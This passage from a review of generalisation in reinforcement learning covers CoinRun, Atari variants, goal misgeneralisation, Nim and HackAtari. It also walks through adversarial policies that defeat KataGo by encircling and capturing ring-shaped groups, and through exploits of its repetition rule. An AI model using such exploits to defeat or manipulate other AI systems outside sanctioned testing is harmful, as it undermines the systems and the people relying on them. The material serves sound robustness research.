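Closing the gap took more levels in RandomMazes, a harder game in which the agent sees only the nearby part of the maze and needs a memory. After training on 16,000 mazes, the deeper network solved 99% of those mazes and 87% of new ones. With 128,000 training mazes, it solved about 99% of both.

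CoinRun became the first of 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game and found that agents needed up to 10,000 to score as well on new levels as on training levels. Larger networks again did better on new levels. In many games, once the training set was big enough, adding levels also raised the training score, which is unusual in supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues think easy levels help an agent learn skills it can use on hard ones.

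They also presented levels in a fixed order, as Atari games do. Each game started at the same first level and moved to the next only when the agent succeeded. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general. Steady progress through a fixed series of levels is therefore weak evidence of general skill.

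### Atari games with the switches changed

Procedural generation doesn't help with existing games that have only a few versions. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used the mode and difficulty switches of the original Atari console. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on only the default version of each of four games, then tested it on other versions.

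In the table, "regularised" means training included dropout and weight decay. The last two columns give the scores of an agent trained on the altered version for the same length of time and an agent that only repeats the best single action.

| Altered version | DQN | DQN, regularised | Trained on this version | One action repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster and heavier traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
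| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 | 193 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179 | 290 | 518 | 175 |

The failures differ in severity. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, DQN scored 31.4 on the default version, but in heavier traffic it did worse than an agent that always presses one direction. In Breakout with hidden bricks, it kept 60% of its normal score of 72.5, probably because the ball and paddle looked and moved as before.

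Freeway also provides direct evidence of overfitting to the default version. As training went on, scores in heavier traffic rose and then fell, while the default score kept improving. The other three games showed no clear rise and fall.

### What regularisation does to a policy

The classical remedies for overfitting apply to a policy network much as they do to an image classifier:

- Weight decay makes it costly for an action to depend on some small detail of one level, because this usually takes large weights.
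- Dropout discourages the policy from letting an action depend on one unit that happens to recognise a particular level, because that unit is sometimes off.
- Image augmentation alters the picture but not the game. Cobbe and colleagues used a form of Cutout, which covers random rectangles of the screen with random colours. The reward for each action stays the same, so a policy does badly in training if it relies on any one patch.

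For agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels, weight decay and dropout both noticeably narrowed the gap. Dropout helped less, even though the agents using it trained for twice as long. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using averages over many examples, also raised test scores, as did Cutout. Combining weight decay, Cutout and batch normalisation was only slightly better than using one of them, so they may all address much the same problem.

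Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of these. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's choices with random moves or rewarded the agent for varying its choices. This seems to conflict with the maze results, where sticky actions and random starts together did little to prevent overfitting. The games differ, though, and Cobbe and colleagues expect the benefit to vary widely between environments.

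Regularisation did less for the Atari agents. In Freeway, much of the apparent gain in heavier traffic only brought the agent up to the score it would get by always pressing one direction. The gain with cars that change speed is more convincing. In Breakout, regularisation lowered the score with hidden bricks and cut the score on the default game from 72.5 to 34.1, partly because dropout slows learning.

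Regularisation helped most clearly when the agents trained further. After another 50 million frames on the version of Hero that starts at level 5, the regularised network scored 4,105 and the ordinary one 497. A new network trained for 100 million frames on that version scored 5,027. Regularisation made the old weights a much better starting point, which may be one reason why earlier studies of fine-tuning disagreed.

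### Domain randomisation

Augmentation changes only what the agent sees. Domain randomisation can also change how the world behaves. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws properties such as colours, weights and friction at random. With N settings ω₁ to ω_N, training looks for the policy π with the highest average return:

J(π) = (1/N) · Σ R(π, ωᵢ)

If the settings vary widely enough, a real machine may behave like one more variation. A well-known success is the robot hand that OpenAI presented in 2019. Its network trained entirely in simulation, and the training program widened the range of settings as the network improved. The real hand could then manipulate a Rubik's Cube, while a conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn. The hand solved 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the most difficult ones.

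This method requires a simulator that developers can vary freely, and recent work shows that agents still overfit without one. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained simulated bodies under a few sets of physical conditions. Standard PPO did well under those conditions but significantly worse under new ones.

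Their own method used a larger group of validation environments that returned only a total score. An evolutionary search proposed changes to the training reward, PPO trained a policy on each version of the reward, and the search favoured the versions whose policies scored best in validation. This worked about as well as domain randomisation with full access to both groups of environments, but it still required many varied environments.

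Two studies from 2025 also start from agents trained with little variety. Moulin and Elbers (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, trained 3,000 agents on 20 CoinRun levels each and tested them on 500 new ones. They then used these results to train a second network to predict an agent's test score from its weights. Adding this prediction to PPO's training objective produced agents that did better on new levels. But training lasted only 150,000 steps, so the study provides little evidence about agents that have mastered the game.

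In *Overcoming Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning via Gaussian Process Diffusion Policy*, Horprasert, Apriaskar and colleagues (2025) report that their method achieved returns 68% to 123% higher than competing methods when conditions changed for a simulated two-legged walker. But the method needs the unusual states to appear somewhere in its training data, so the result isn't evidence that it can handle wholly unfamiliar ones.

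### The coin that moved

Closing the gap between training and test scores shows only that an agent does well on new levels from the same generator. In CoinRun, thousands of levels differed in layout, obstacles and monsters, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

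The score alone can hide this failure. In a replication with 100,000 training levels, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and ran past it, and it may have done slightly better than the baseline only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

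Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. "Goal" here describes only what the agent's behaviour brings about. The Breakout agent that failed when a rectangle appeared in the background is different, because it no longer played competently.

To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of a path τ that an agent takes. One averages over agents that each pursue some reward R, and the other over fixed policies d that need not pursue anything:

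p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the weight given to each reward or policy before anyone has seen the path. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low but its paths are, on average, more probable under the first formula. In a small grid world, the method correctly identified a policy that walked efficiently to the goal's old position. It also correctly classified a policy as not pursuing a goal when that policy had memorised one route and got stuck from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger environments.

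The researchers tested two of the several rewards that could explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour, one for reaching the wall at the end of each level and one for moving right. They made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but this one passed through in all 114 trials where it reached the wall, which suggests that its rule was to move right. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values next to the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The agent's movements and its reward estimates had therefore come to depend on different cues, and neither depended on the coin.

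### How many levels must separate the cues?

More levels of the original kind could not have corrected this. Suppose a share α of the training levels has the coin somewhere else, and an agent that always runs right picks up such a coin by accident with probability q. If both agents survive every level, it loses

α · (1 − q)

of the reward that a coin-seeking agent earns. When α is zero, the loss is zero in a hundred levels or a hundred million. Varying the monsters and platforms prevents the agent from relying on particular monsters and platforms, but "right" and "coin" still go together in every level.

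Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. If q is 0.55, an agent that runs right loses less than 1% of the reward in that mixture, yet most agents still learned to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level also worked, even when the coin could be anywhere in the test levels.

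In other games, agents needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a region near the corner helped, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. In another maze, the training target was a yellow line. When the researchers replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so this was an error only if the designers meant the shape.

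Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of informative levels, α, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They first proved a result for the case where rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that follows the wrong goal everywhere can count as nearly optimal. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but doesn't show that training will produce it.

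In experiments with ordinary domain randomisation, agents went to the usual corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a game where agents collected more keys than they needed to open chests, but only 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

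Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents more often on the levels where they did worst compared with what was possible. For a policy π in level θ, this shortfall, called regret, is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. If the training program keeps levels with high regret and replays them, even rare informative levels come up often. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels were informative.

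The most capable version worked in all three games at every share above zero the researchers tried. But it calculated the best possible return in each level exactly, which is rarely feasible outside such simple games. When it estimated that return from the agent's best score so far, it did worse than ordinary domain randomisation in the game with keys and chests.

Replaying levels can't help if the cheese is in the corner in all of them. One variant of the method also made small random edits to its levels, and it succeeded even when every starting level had the cheese in the corner, as long as the researchers let the edits move the cheese. The researchers didn't have to tell the program that the corner was a misleading cue.

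## Superhuman Go programs in unusual positions, 2022 to 2026

A program that learns a board game by playing against itself needs no level generator, because its opponent improves along with it, so it keeps facing new problems. The most thoroughly tested example is KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu developed and released in 2019. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

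### Self-play and search

KataGo's network looks at a position s and produces a policy P(s, a) over the possible moves a, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. The program then explores a tree of possible continuations. At each step, programs of this kind follow the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves in that position, Q(s, a) is the average estimate of the positions the move led to, and c is a constant. The search mostly tries moves that the policy favours at first, and good results count for more later. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

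KataGo trains by playing against itself. Its policy learns to match the moves selected by search, and its value estimate learns to predict the winner. Search improves on the network's initial choices, and the network learns from those improvements, so the program gets stronger. But it learns only about positions that arise in these games.

KataGo is superhuman by ordinary measures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated its rating from matches between programs, starting from a related program that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. They estimated that KataGo is stronger than every human player from about 128 visits. At 512 visits, its rating was more than 600 points above the top-ranked person's, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

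A match in July 2026 suggests the same thing. Shin Jin-seo, the leading Korean professional, played KataGo with a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours a game against KataGo's 20 seconds a move. He lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points, according to the newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo made up most of the head start in the second game, but Shin won the third by 11.5 points, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* also reported his series win.

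### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained another program, which they call the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it had no access to that network's weights. Untrained, it would have lost every game to the full program, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

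The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed before it had secured its territory under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers gave KataGo a fixed rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games, so they trained a new one.

The new adversary builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, joining its own stones into a ring as it does so. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

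| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo avoid some mistakes. In ten positions where it had made the decisive mistake with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. A search of 10 million visits also takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

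The adversary plays badly. A Go novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked as a novice. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. Calculating a rating from a chain of matches relies on there being no such circles, so KataGo's rating predicts its results only against opponents that play more or less normally.

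People can use the pattern too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the server, and he also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, so the idea behind the attack transferred to Leela Zero better than the adversary's own play did.

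### Why self-play leaves the gap

Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work by the same researchers, KataGo's developer explains that self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups reasonably well, but little of what KataGo learns from them carries over to rings. Rings vary in size, in the shape of the group inside and in how many empty points each group has left, so the number of cases is enormous. An adversary uses only one or two of them because it gains nothing by finding more.

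These positions are legal and reachable from an empty board. In the terms Witty and colleagues used for Amidar, they are off-policy states, which another player can bring about but the trained agent rarely does. The rules and the board are unchanged, so the distribution shift comes entirely from the opponent.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

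Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two repairs of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups.

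The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each version. The 27% figure is from *Beyond the Board*.

| Version under attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

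The rates aren't strictly comparable because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time, but each trained defence worked against the attacks used in its training and failed against a new variation. For a person, the variations are about equally easy to defend against. The final adversary of the nine rounds used 26% as much computing power as had gone into the version it attacked. Another used less than 5% and won 81% of games when its opponent searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096, so the training had made attacks that use little computing power less effective against deep search.

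The vision transformer lost too, so convolution cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program may explore less when its opponent has the same strength and habits.

They also found an attack that doesn't use rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it did less well against deeper search. According to KataGo's developer, the same shape is common in normal games and usually harmless, and the network's estimates in these positions don't change when the repetition rule does. That looks like a shortcut like those found in image networks, because ignoring the rule gives the right answer in almost every training game.

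Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by playing in a deliberately confused way, even when the program starts with nine extra stones. He said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known this. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remarks fit the earlier experiments, but they aren't a test of any particular program.

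### Does a program with such a weakness count as superhuman?

The online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues for the claim in its title on the grounds that strong human players can beat the strongest programs. Choosing positions that the opponent handles badly is part of playing Go. One of Tseng and colleagues' definitions of robustness sets a similar standard, which KataGo does not meet: no opponent should be able to get the program to make a losing blunder that a person would not make.

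The essay leaves open whether KataGo has one or two bugs or a wide range of misjudgements. The later attacks suggest a wide range, at least for rings of stones, since training on many examples has not eliminated the errors.

The opposing argument is that a failure someone has searched for differs from a failure under an ordinary alteration. In the notation of Kirk and colleagues, the opponent is now part of the context c. An ordinary test picks c without regard to where the policy π is weak and measures the return R(π, c). A search looks for

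min R(π, c) over all c it can reach

If a policy fails in one context out of a million, a successful search will find that context, but a random pick has only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. Very poor performance in the worst context is therefore little evidence about average performance. The adversary needed about a million training games to find its method, whereas Kansky and colleagues tried a single new height for the Breakout paddle.

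Two facts support this argument. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo heavily for about three years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. They also tested simple, strange opponents that played at random, along the edges, in a spiral, or by mirroring KataGo's moves. None did well once KataGo had even four visits, which suggests that strange play alone isn't enough to defeat it.

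A person can learn the method and use it against several programs, so the failure is not limited to one freak sequence of moves. The method also takes far less effort to use than it took to find. For anyone who relies on a program where others gain from its mistakes, the program's worst-case performance is what matters. The Go results are weak evidence about small changes that nobody chose to cause harm, and they shouldn't count as further cases of the raised paddle.

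### Nim, where the right answer is known

No one knows the best move in every Go position, so no one can count how many of KataGo's judgements are wrong. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022), which appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026, used Nim, a game without this problem. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from one of the heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

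The winning rule uses the heap sizes written in binary, as sums of eights, fours, twos and ones. It depends on parity, meaning whether the number of 1s in each column is odd or even. The table shows these counts for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9.

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
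| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

If any count is odd, the player to move can force a win by making every count even. Here the only winning move is to take 7 from the heap of nine, which leaves 2 and makes the counts 0, 2, 2 and 4. Any reply changes exactly one heap, so at least one count becomes odd, and the winner can make every count even again until no heaps are left. Taking 8 instead looks almost the same but loses, because the opponent can remove the heap of three, leaving two pairs of equal heaps, and then answer each move with the same move in the other heap of that pair.

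Zhou and Riis trained agents by self-play and search on boards of five, six and seven heaps. In the position above, the five-heap agent's policy assigned a 97.4% probability to taking 8, and the search tried the winning move only about nine times in about 4.2 million simulated continuations. At the normal starting position, the policy assigned 97.9% to the winning move.

The agents had more blind spots on larger boards. On seven heaps, the policy picked the best move barely more often than chance, and the search found none of the three winning opening moves in over 4 million simulations. Yet training loss kept falling, and the agents' ratings against their own earlier versions rose, though they levelled off on seven heaps.

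The study also reports that the value estimate correctly predicted the winner in 90% of five-heap positions, just over 60% of six-heap positions and about 50% of seven-heap positions. The five-heap figure makes the estimate look better than it is. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions on that board are lost for the player to move, so always predicting a win would also be right 90% of the time. The choice of moves provides stronger evidence.

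To find the cause, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with a table that had a separate entry for each position. The table chose moves with about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. In a variant where each player owns certain heaps and parity doesn't matter, the network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. Both results suggest that parity is the obstacle. Changing one counter can reverse the outcome, and seeing all the heaps but one gives no information about who is winning, so the partial patterns that help in Go don't help here.

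Their networks were small, however, and they don't claim that self-play can never master Nim. Queen Mary University of London, where Riis works, points out that the results don't diminish self-play's success in chess and Go. The study also examines a much larger self-play program, Leela Chess Zero. In a chess position built to imitate Nim, its policy favoured a losing move, but a few steps of search corrected this. In a position from a real game, it examined over a million positions and still missed a forced checkmate in five moves that conventional chess search would typically find almost at once.

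Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a page on Riis's later work, reports that a network given only the current Nim board tends to stay near chance, while one also given the previous position can learn to restore the balance from the change between them. The second network only has to work out how to answer the last move, rather than the parity of the whole board.

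## Simplified Atari games with people as the comparison, 2025

An agent may score badly on an altered game simply because the game has become harder. Witty and colleagues checked for this in Amidar by training new agents on each altered version. In May 2025, Blüml and colleagues instead used people as the comparison. They altered 17 Atari games, mostly in ways meant to make them easier, and had people play 15 of the altered versions. If people do at least as well as before while trained agents do much worse, added difficulty is a poor explanation for the agents' drop in score.

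### Changing a game through its memory

The variants come from HackAtari, a program that sits between the agent and the emulated console. An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which hold most of what changes during play, such as the position of each car. HackAtari overwrites some of these bytes while the game is running. The original game program then continues with the new values, so the picture, collisions and scoring remain consistent with each other.

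In Freeway, one variant stops all the cars, so the chicken only has to walk around them. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to rescue a baby kangaroo while punching monkeys and dodging coconuts. One variant removes the monkeys and coconuts. In Space Invaders, one variant moves the shields one pixel to the right, and another moves them three. Other variants change only a colour.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) point out in *JAXtari* that this method can change only what the game keeps in memory, and that in practice it mostly switches things off. The ladders in Kangaroo, for example, are not in memory, so HackAtari can't move them.

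### Agents and participants

The main comparison covered DQN, two later variants of it (Munchausen DQN and i-DQN), PPO, IMPALA and, in some games, C51. Each agent had trained only on the original game, for 200 million frames. Blüml and colleagues trained PPO themselves and took the others from published collections. Every agent then played 30 games of each version of the game, with sticky actions, and the researchers averaged the middle half of its scores to keep outliers from distorting the result.

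The participants came from an online recruitment site. Each person practised one unaltered game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played one altered version for 15 minutes. They received £7 and a bonus of up to £3 that depended on their scores.

The study's counts are slightly inconsistent. It reports that 160 people completed the experiment, but one of its reasons for analysing only 128 is that some had not completed it. That leaves eight or nine people per game. The study also mentions 50 game configurations, but its tables list 49 (17 originals and 32 variants).

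### Shields moved by one and three pixels

Moving the shields in Space Invaders directly tests whether shifting one element by a pixel can ruin a trained agent's performance. The console's picture is 160 pixels wide and the agents see it shrunk to 84, so a one-pixel shift is only about half a pixel to them.

| Player | Normal game | Shields 1 pixel right | Shields 3 pixels right |
|---|---|---|---|
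| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
| Munchausen DQN | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 |
| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |
| Participants | 238 | not tested | 287 |
| Random moves | 138 | 118 | 126 |

When the shields were shifted by one pixel, DQN lost 69% of its score and Munchausen DQN lost 54%, while the other three agents did about as well as before. But scores in this game vary a lot. DQN's 95% confidence interval was 2,305 to 7,020 in the normal game and 949 to 2,302 after the shift, a gap of only three points between the intervals. Munchausen DQN's intervals overlap. The evidence that a one-pixel shift can greatly reduce scores therefore comes mainly from one of the five agents.

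At three pixels the evidence is much stronger. DQN and two related algorithms lost between 68% and 89% of their scores, and their intervals before and after the change are far apart. PPO lost 18% and IMPALA 28%, but each one's intervals before and after overlap, so the true loss could be close to zero. Both use a deeper image network of the kind that also did better on new CoinRun levels. They also learn by a different method from the DQN family, so either the network or the method could explain their steadier scores.

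No agent's score fell to the level of random play, and even DQN, with 475 points, beat the participants' average. After a shift of a few pixels, some agents can lose most of their score while others lose very little.

### The other fourteen games

The table gives scores before and after the change for the other games that people played. The decision-tree agent is the same readable, object-based type that exposed the shortcut in Pong.

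| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | Decision tree | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, player looks like a paint roller | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 116 → 116 | 115 → 360 |
| Asterix, a different hero | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 883 → 4,000 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
| Bank Heist, police cars replace two banks | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 720 → 108 | 269 → 242 |
| Bowling, only the top two pins | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 | 51 → 0 | 110 → 192 |
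| Boxing, player is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 51 → 51 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 21 → 21 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 30 → 41 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, ice floes in an easy layout | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,931 → 70 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, a different level | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 3,620 → 90 | 997 → 674 |
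| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 16 → 17 | −15 → −12 |
| River Raid, limited firing | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,230 → 2,741 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 11,550 → 11,250 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

Some changes also alter how many points are on offer. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an agent that moves at random, R, from each score S:

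performance change = ((S_altered − R_altered) − (S_original − R_original)) / |S_original − R_original|

A value of −100% means the agent does no better than random play. By this measure, PPO lost more than half its score in 13 of the 15 games and IMPALA in 10. Both counts include Bowling, where the agents' raw scores rose but the random agent's score rose by more.

IMPALA was still superhuman on average across the variants, but it outscored the participants in only five of the altered games, down from 12 of the 15 originals. PPO went from 12 to two, with a near tie in Boxing.

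### Why the agents failed

The colour changes don't alter the rules or layout, so the agents must have failed to recognise something on the screen. In Breakout, PPO usually scored 391. It scored 413 when all the bricks turned red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball, the two objects it had to track, turned red. In Boxing, turning the player red took all six image-based agents from near-total victory to roughly a draw.

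The simplified versions of Kangaroo and Seaquest remove the enemies and add nothing unfamiliar. This makes survival easier but also removes a source of points, which is why the random agent's score in Seaquest fell from 70 to 0. The participants could still earn points by rescuing divers in Seaquest, and by collecting fruit and reaching the baby in Kangaroo. Those points are also available in the original games, so a policy that had learned to collect them should have kept scoring. PPO scored zero in both simplified games, which suggests that nearly all its points had come from the enemies. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents in their rebuilt version of Kangaroo find the same shortcut as agents in the original.

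In Freeway, which agent did better depended on where the cars were stopped. Munchausen DQN scored 0.4 and IMPALA 35 when the cars were stopped at set positions on the road, but they scored 40 and 11 when the cars were stopped at the edge of the screen. Both versions are easier than the normal game, yet neither agent could handle both. Testing only one version would have led a developer to the wrong conclusion about which agent was more robust.

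### Were the altered games really easier?

Participants' average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man. The new Ms. Pac-Man level was probably harder for people too, so the agents' losses in that game are weaker evidence of overfitting.

Many of these differences are uncertain because so few people played each game. The confidence intervals before and after the change are clearly separate in only six games: Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest. In Asterix, the random agent's score also rose about ninefold, so part of the participants' gain came from more generous scoring.

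Everyone also played the altered version last, after practicing the original for 25 to 30 minutes. Some of the improvement must be ordinary learning, and no group played the original twice to show how much. Starting half the participants on the altered game would have helped separate the effect of practice from the effect of the change. Practice is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in Kangaroo, but it could account for all of the small gain in Space Invaders.

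These weaknesses matter less for the main result than they might seem to. The altered games can rule out difficulty as the cause of the agents' collapse without being easier, as long as they are not much harder, and the human scores support this in nearly every case. *HackAtari* (2024), an earlier and smaller test, found the same pattern. PPO's scores dropped on every variation, while people's scores rose on all except Boxing. It also showed that agents can learn the variants when they train on them.

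### What people bring to the game

Blüml and colleagues conclude in their title that deep reinforcement learning agents are "not even close to human intelligence". The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because the agents and the people differed in far more than intelligence.

People who play Freeway know from years around cars that a parked one can't run anybody over. The agent has only seen moving traffic, where it could earn full reward just by timing its steps to a familiar pattern. It also didn't need to learn that a boxer in red trunks is still a boxer. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Human-level but not human-like*, also conclude that deep reinforcement learning agents don't use visual information as people do.

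The participants were also close to beginners. They lost at Pong by 15 points on average, whereas the human reference score that Atari researchers commonly use is a win by about 15. Beginners have few habits fitted to one version of a game, so they have less to lose when it changes. The agents, by contrast, had the equivalent of about 38 days of practice. Experienced players would have made a better comparison, although it seems very unlikely that one would score zero in Kangaroo because the monkeys had been removed.

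A test of learning ability alone would have to give people and agents similar experience, for instance by training the agents on many games before the altered one, or by giving people a game whose objects look unfamiliar. The 2025 study tests the narrower, more practical question of whether a high score in one version of a game predicts good play in a version that people find no harder. For most of these agents and most of these changes, a high score in the original game did not predict good play in the altered one.

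### Agents that work from objects

One possible remedy is to give the agent information about the objects on the screen so that it doesn't have to find them itself, as Vicarious had done for Schema Networks. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents of this kind. One received a stack of simple image layers, one for each type of object, without colours. It scored about as well as before with the red boxer (96, compared with 97) and with the red paddle and ball (390, compared with 371). But its score fell from 1,800 to 0 in Kangaroo and from 2,013 to 0 in Seaquest. The agent could now recognise the objects, but it still had the same narrow way of earning points.

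The decision-tree agent lost less than 30% of its score in nine of the 15 games, but its scores were often low to begin with. It averaged 21 points in Breakout, compared with PPO's 391, and scored nothing in either version of Kangaroo.

An agent whose neural network received the objects' coordinates as a plain list did surprisingly badly when objects were moved. In a variant of Bowling where the player stands further to the right, this agent's score dropped from 99 to 0, while the score of PPO, which works from the image, dropped from 67 to 63.

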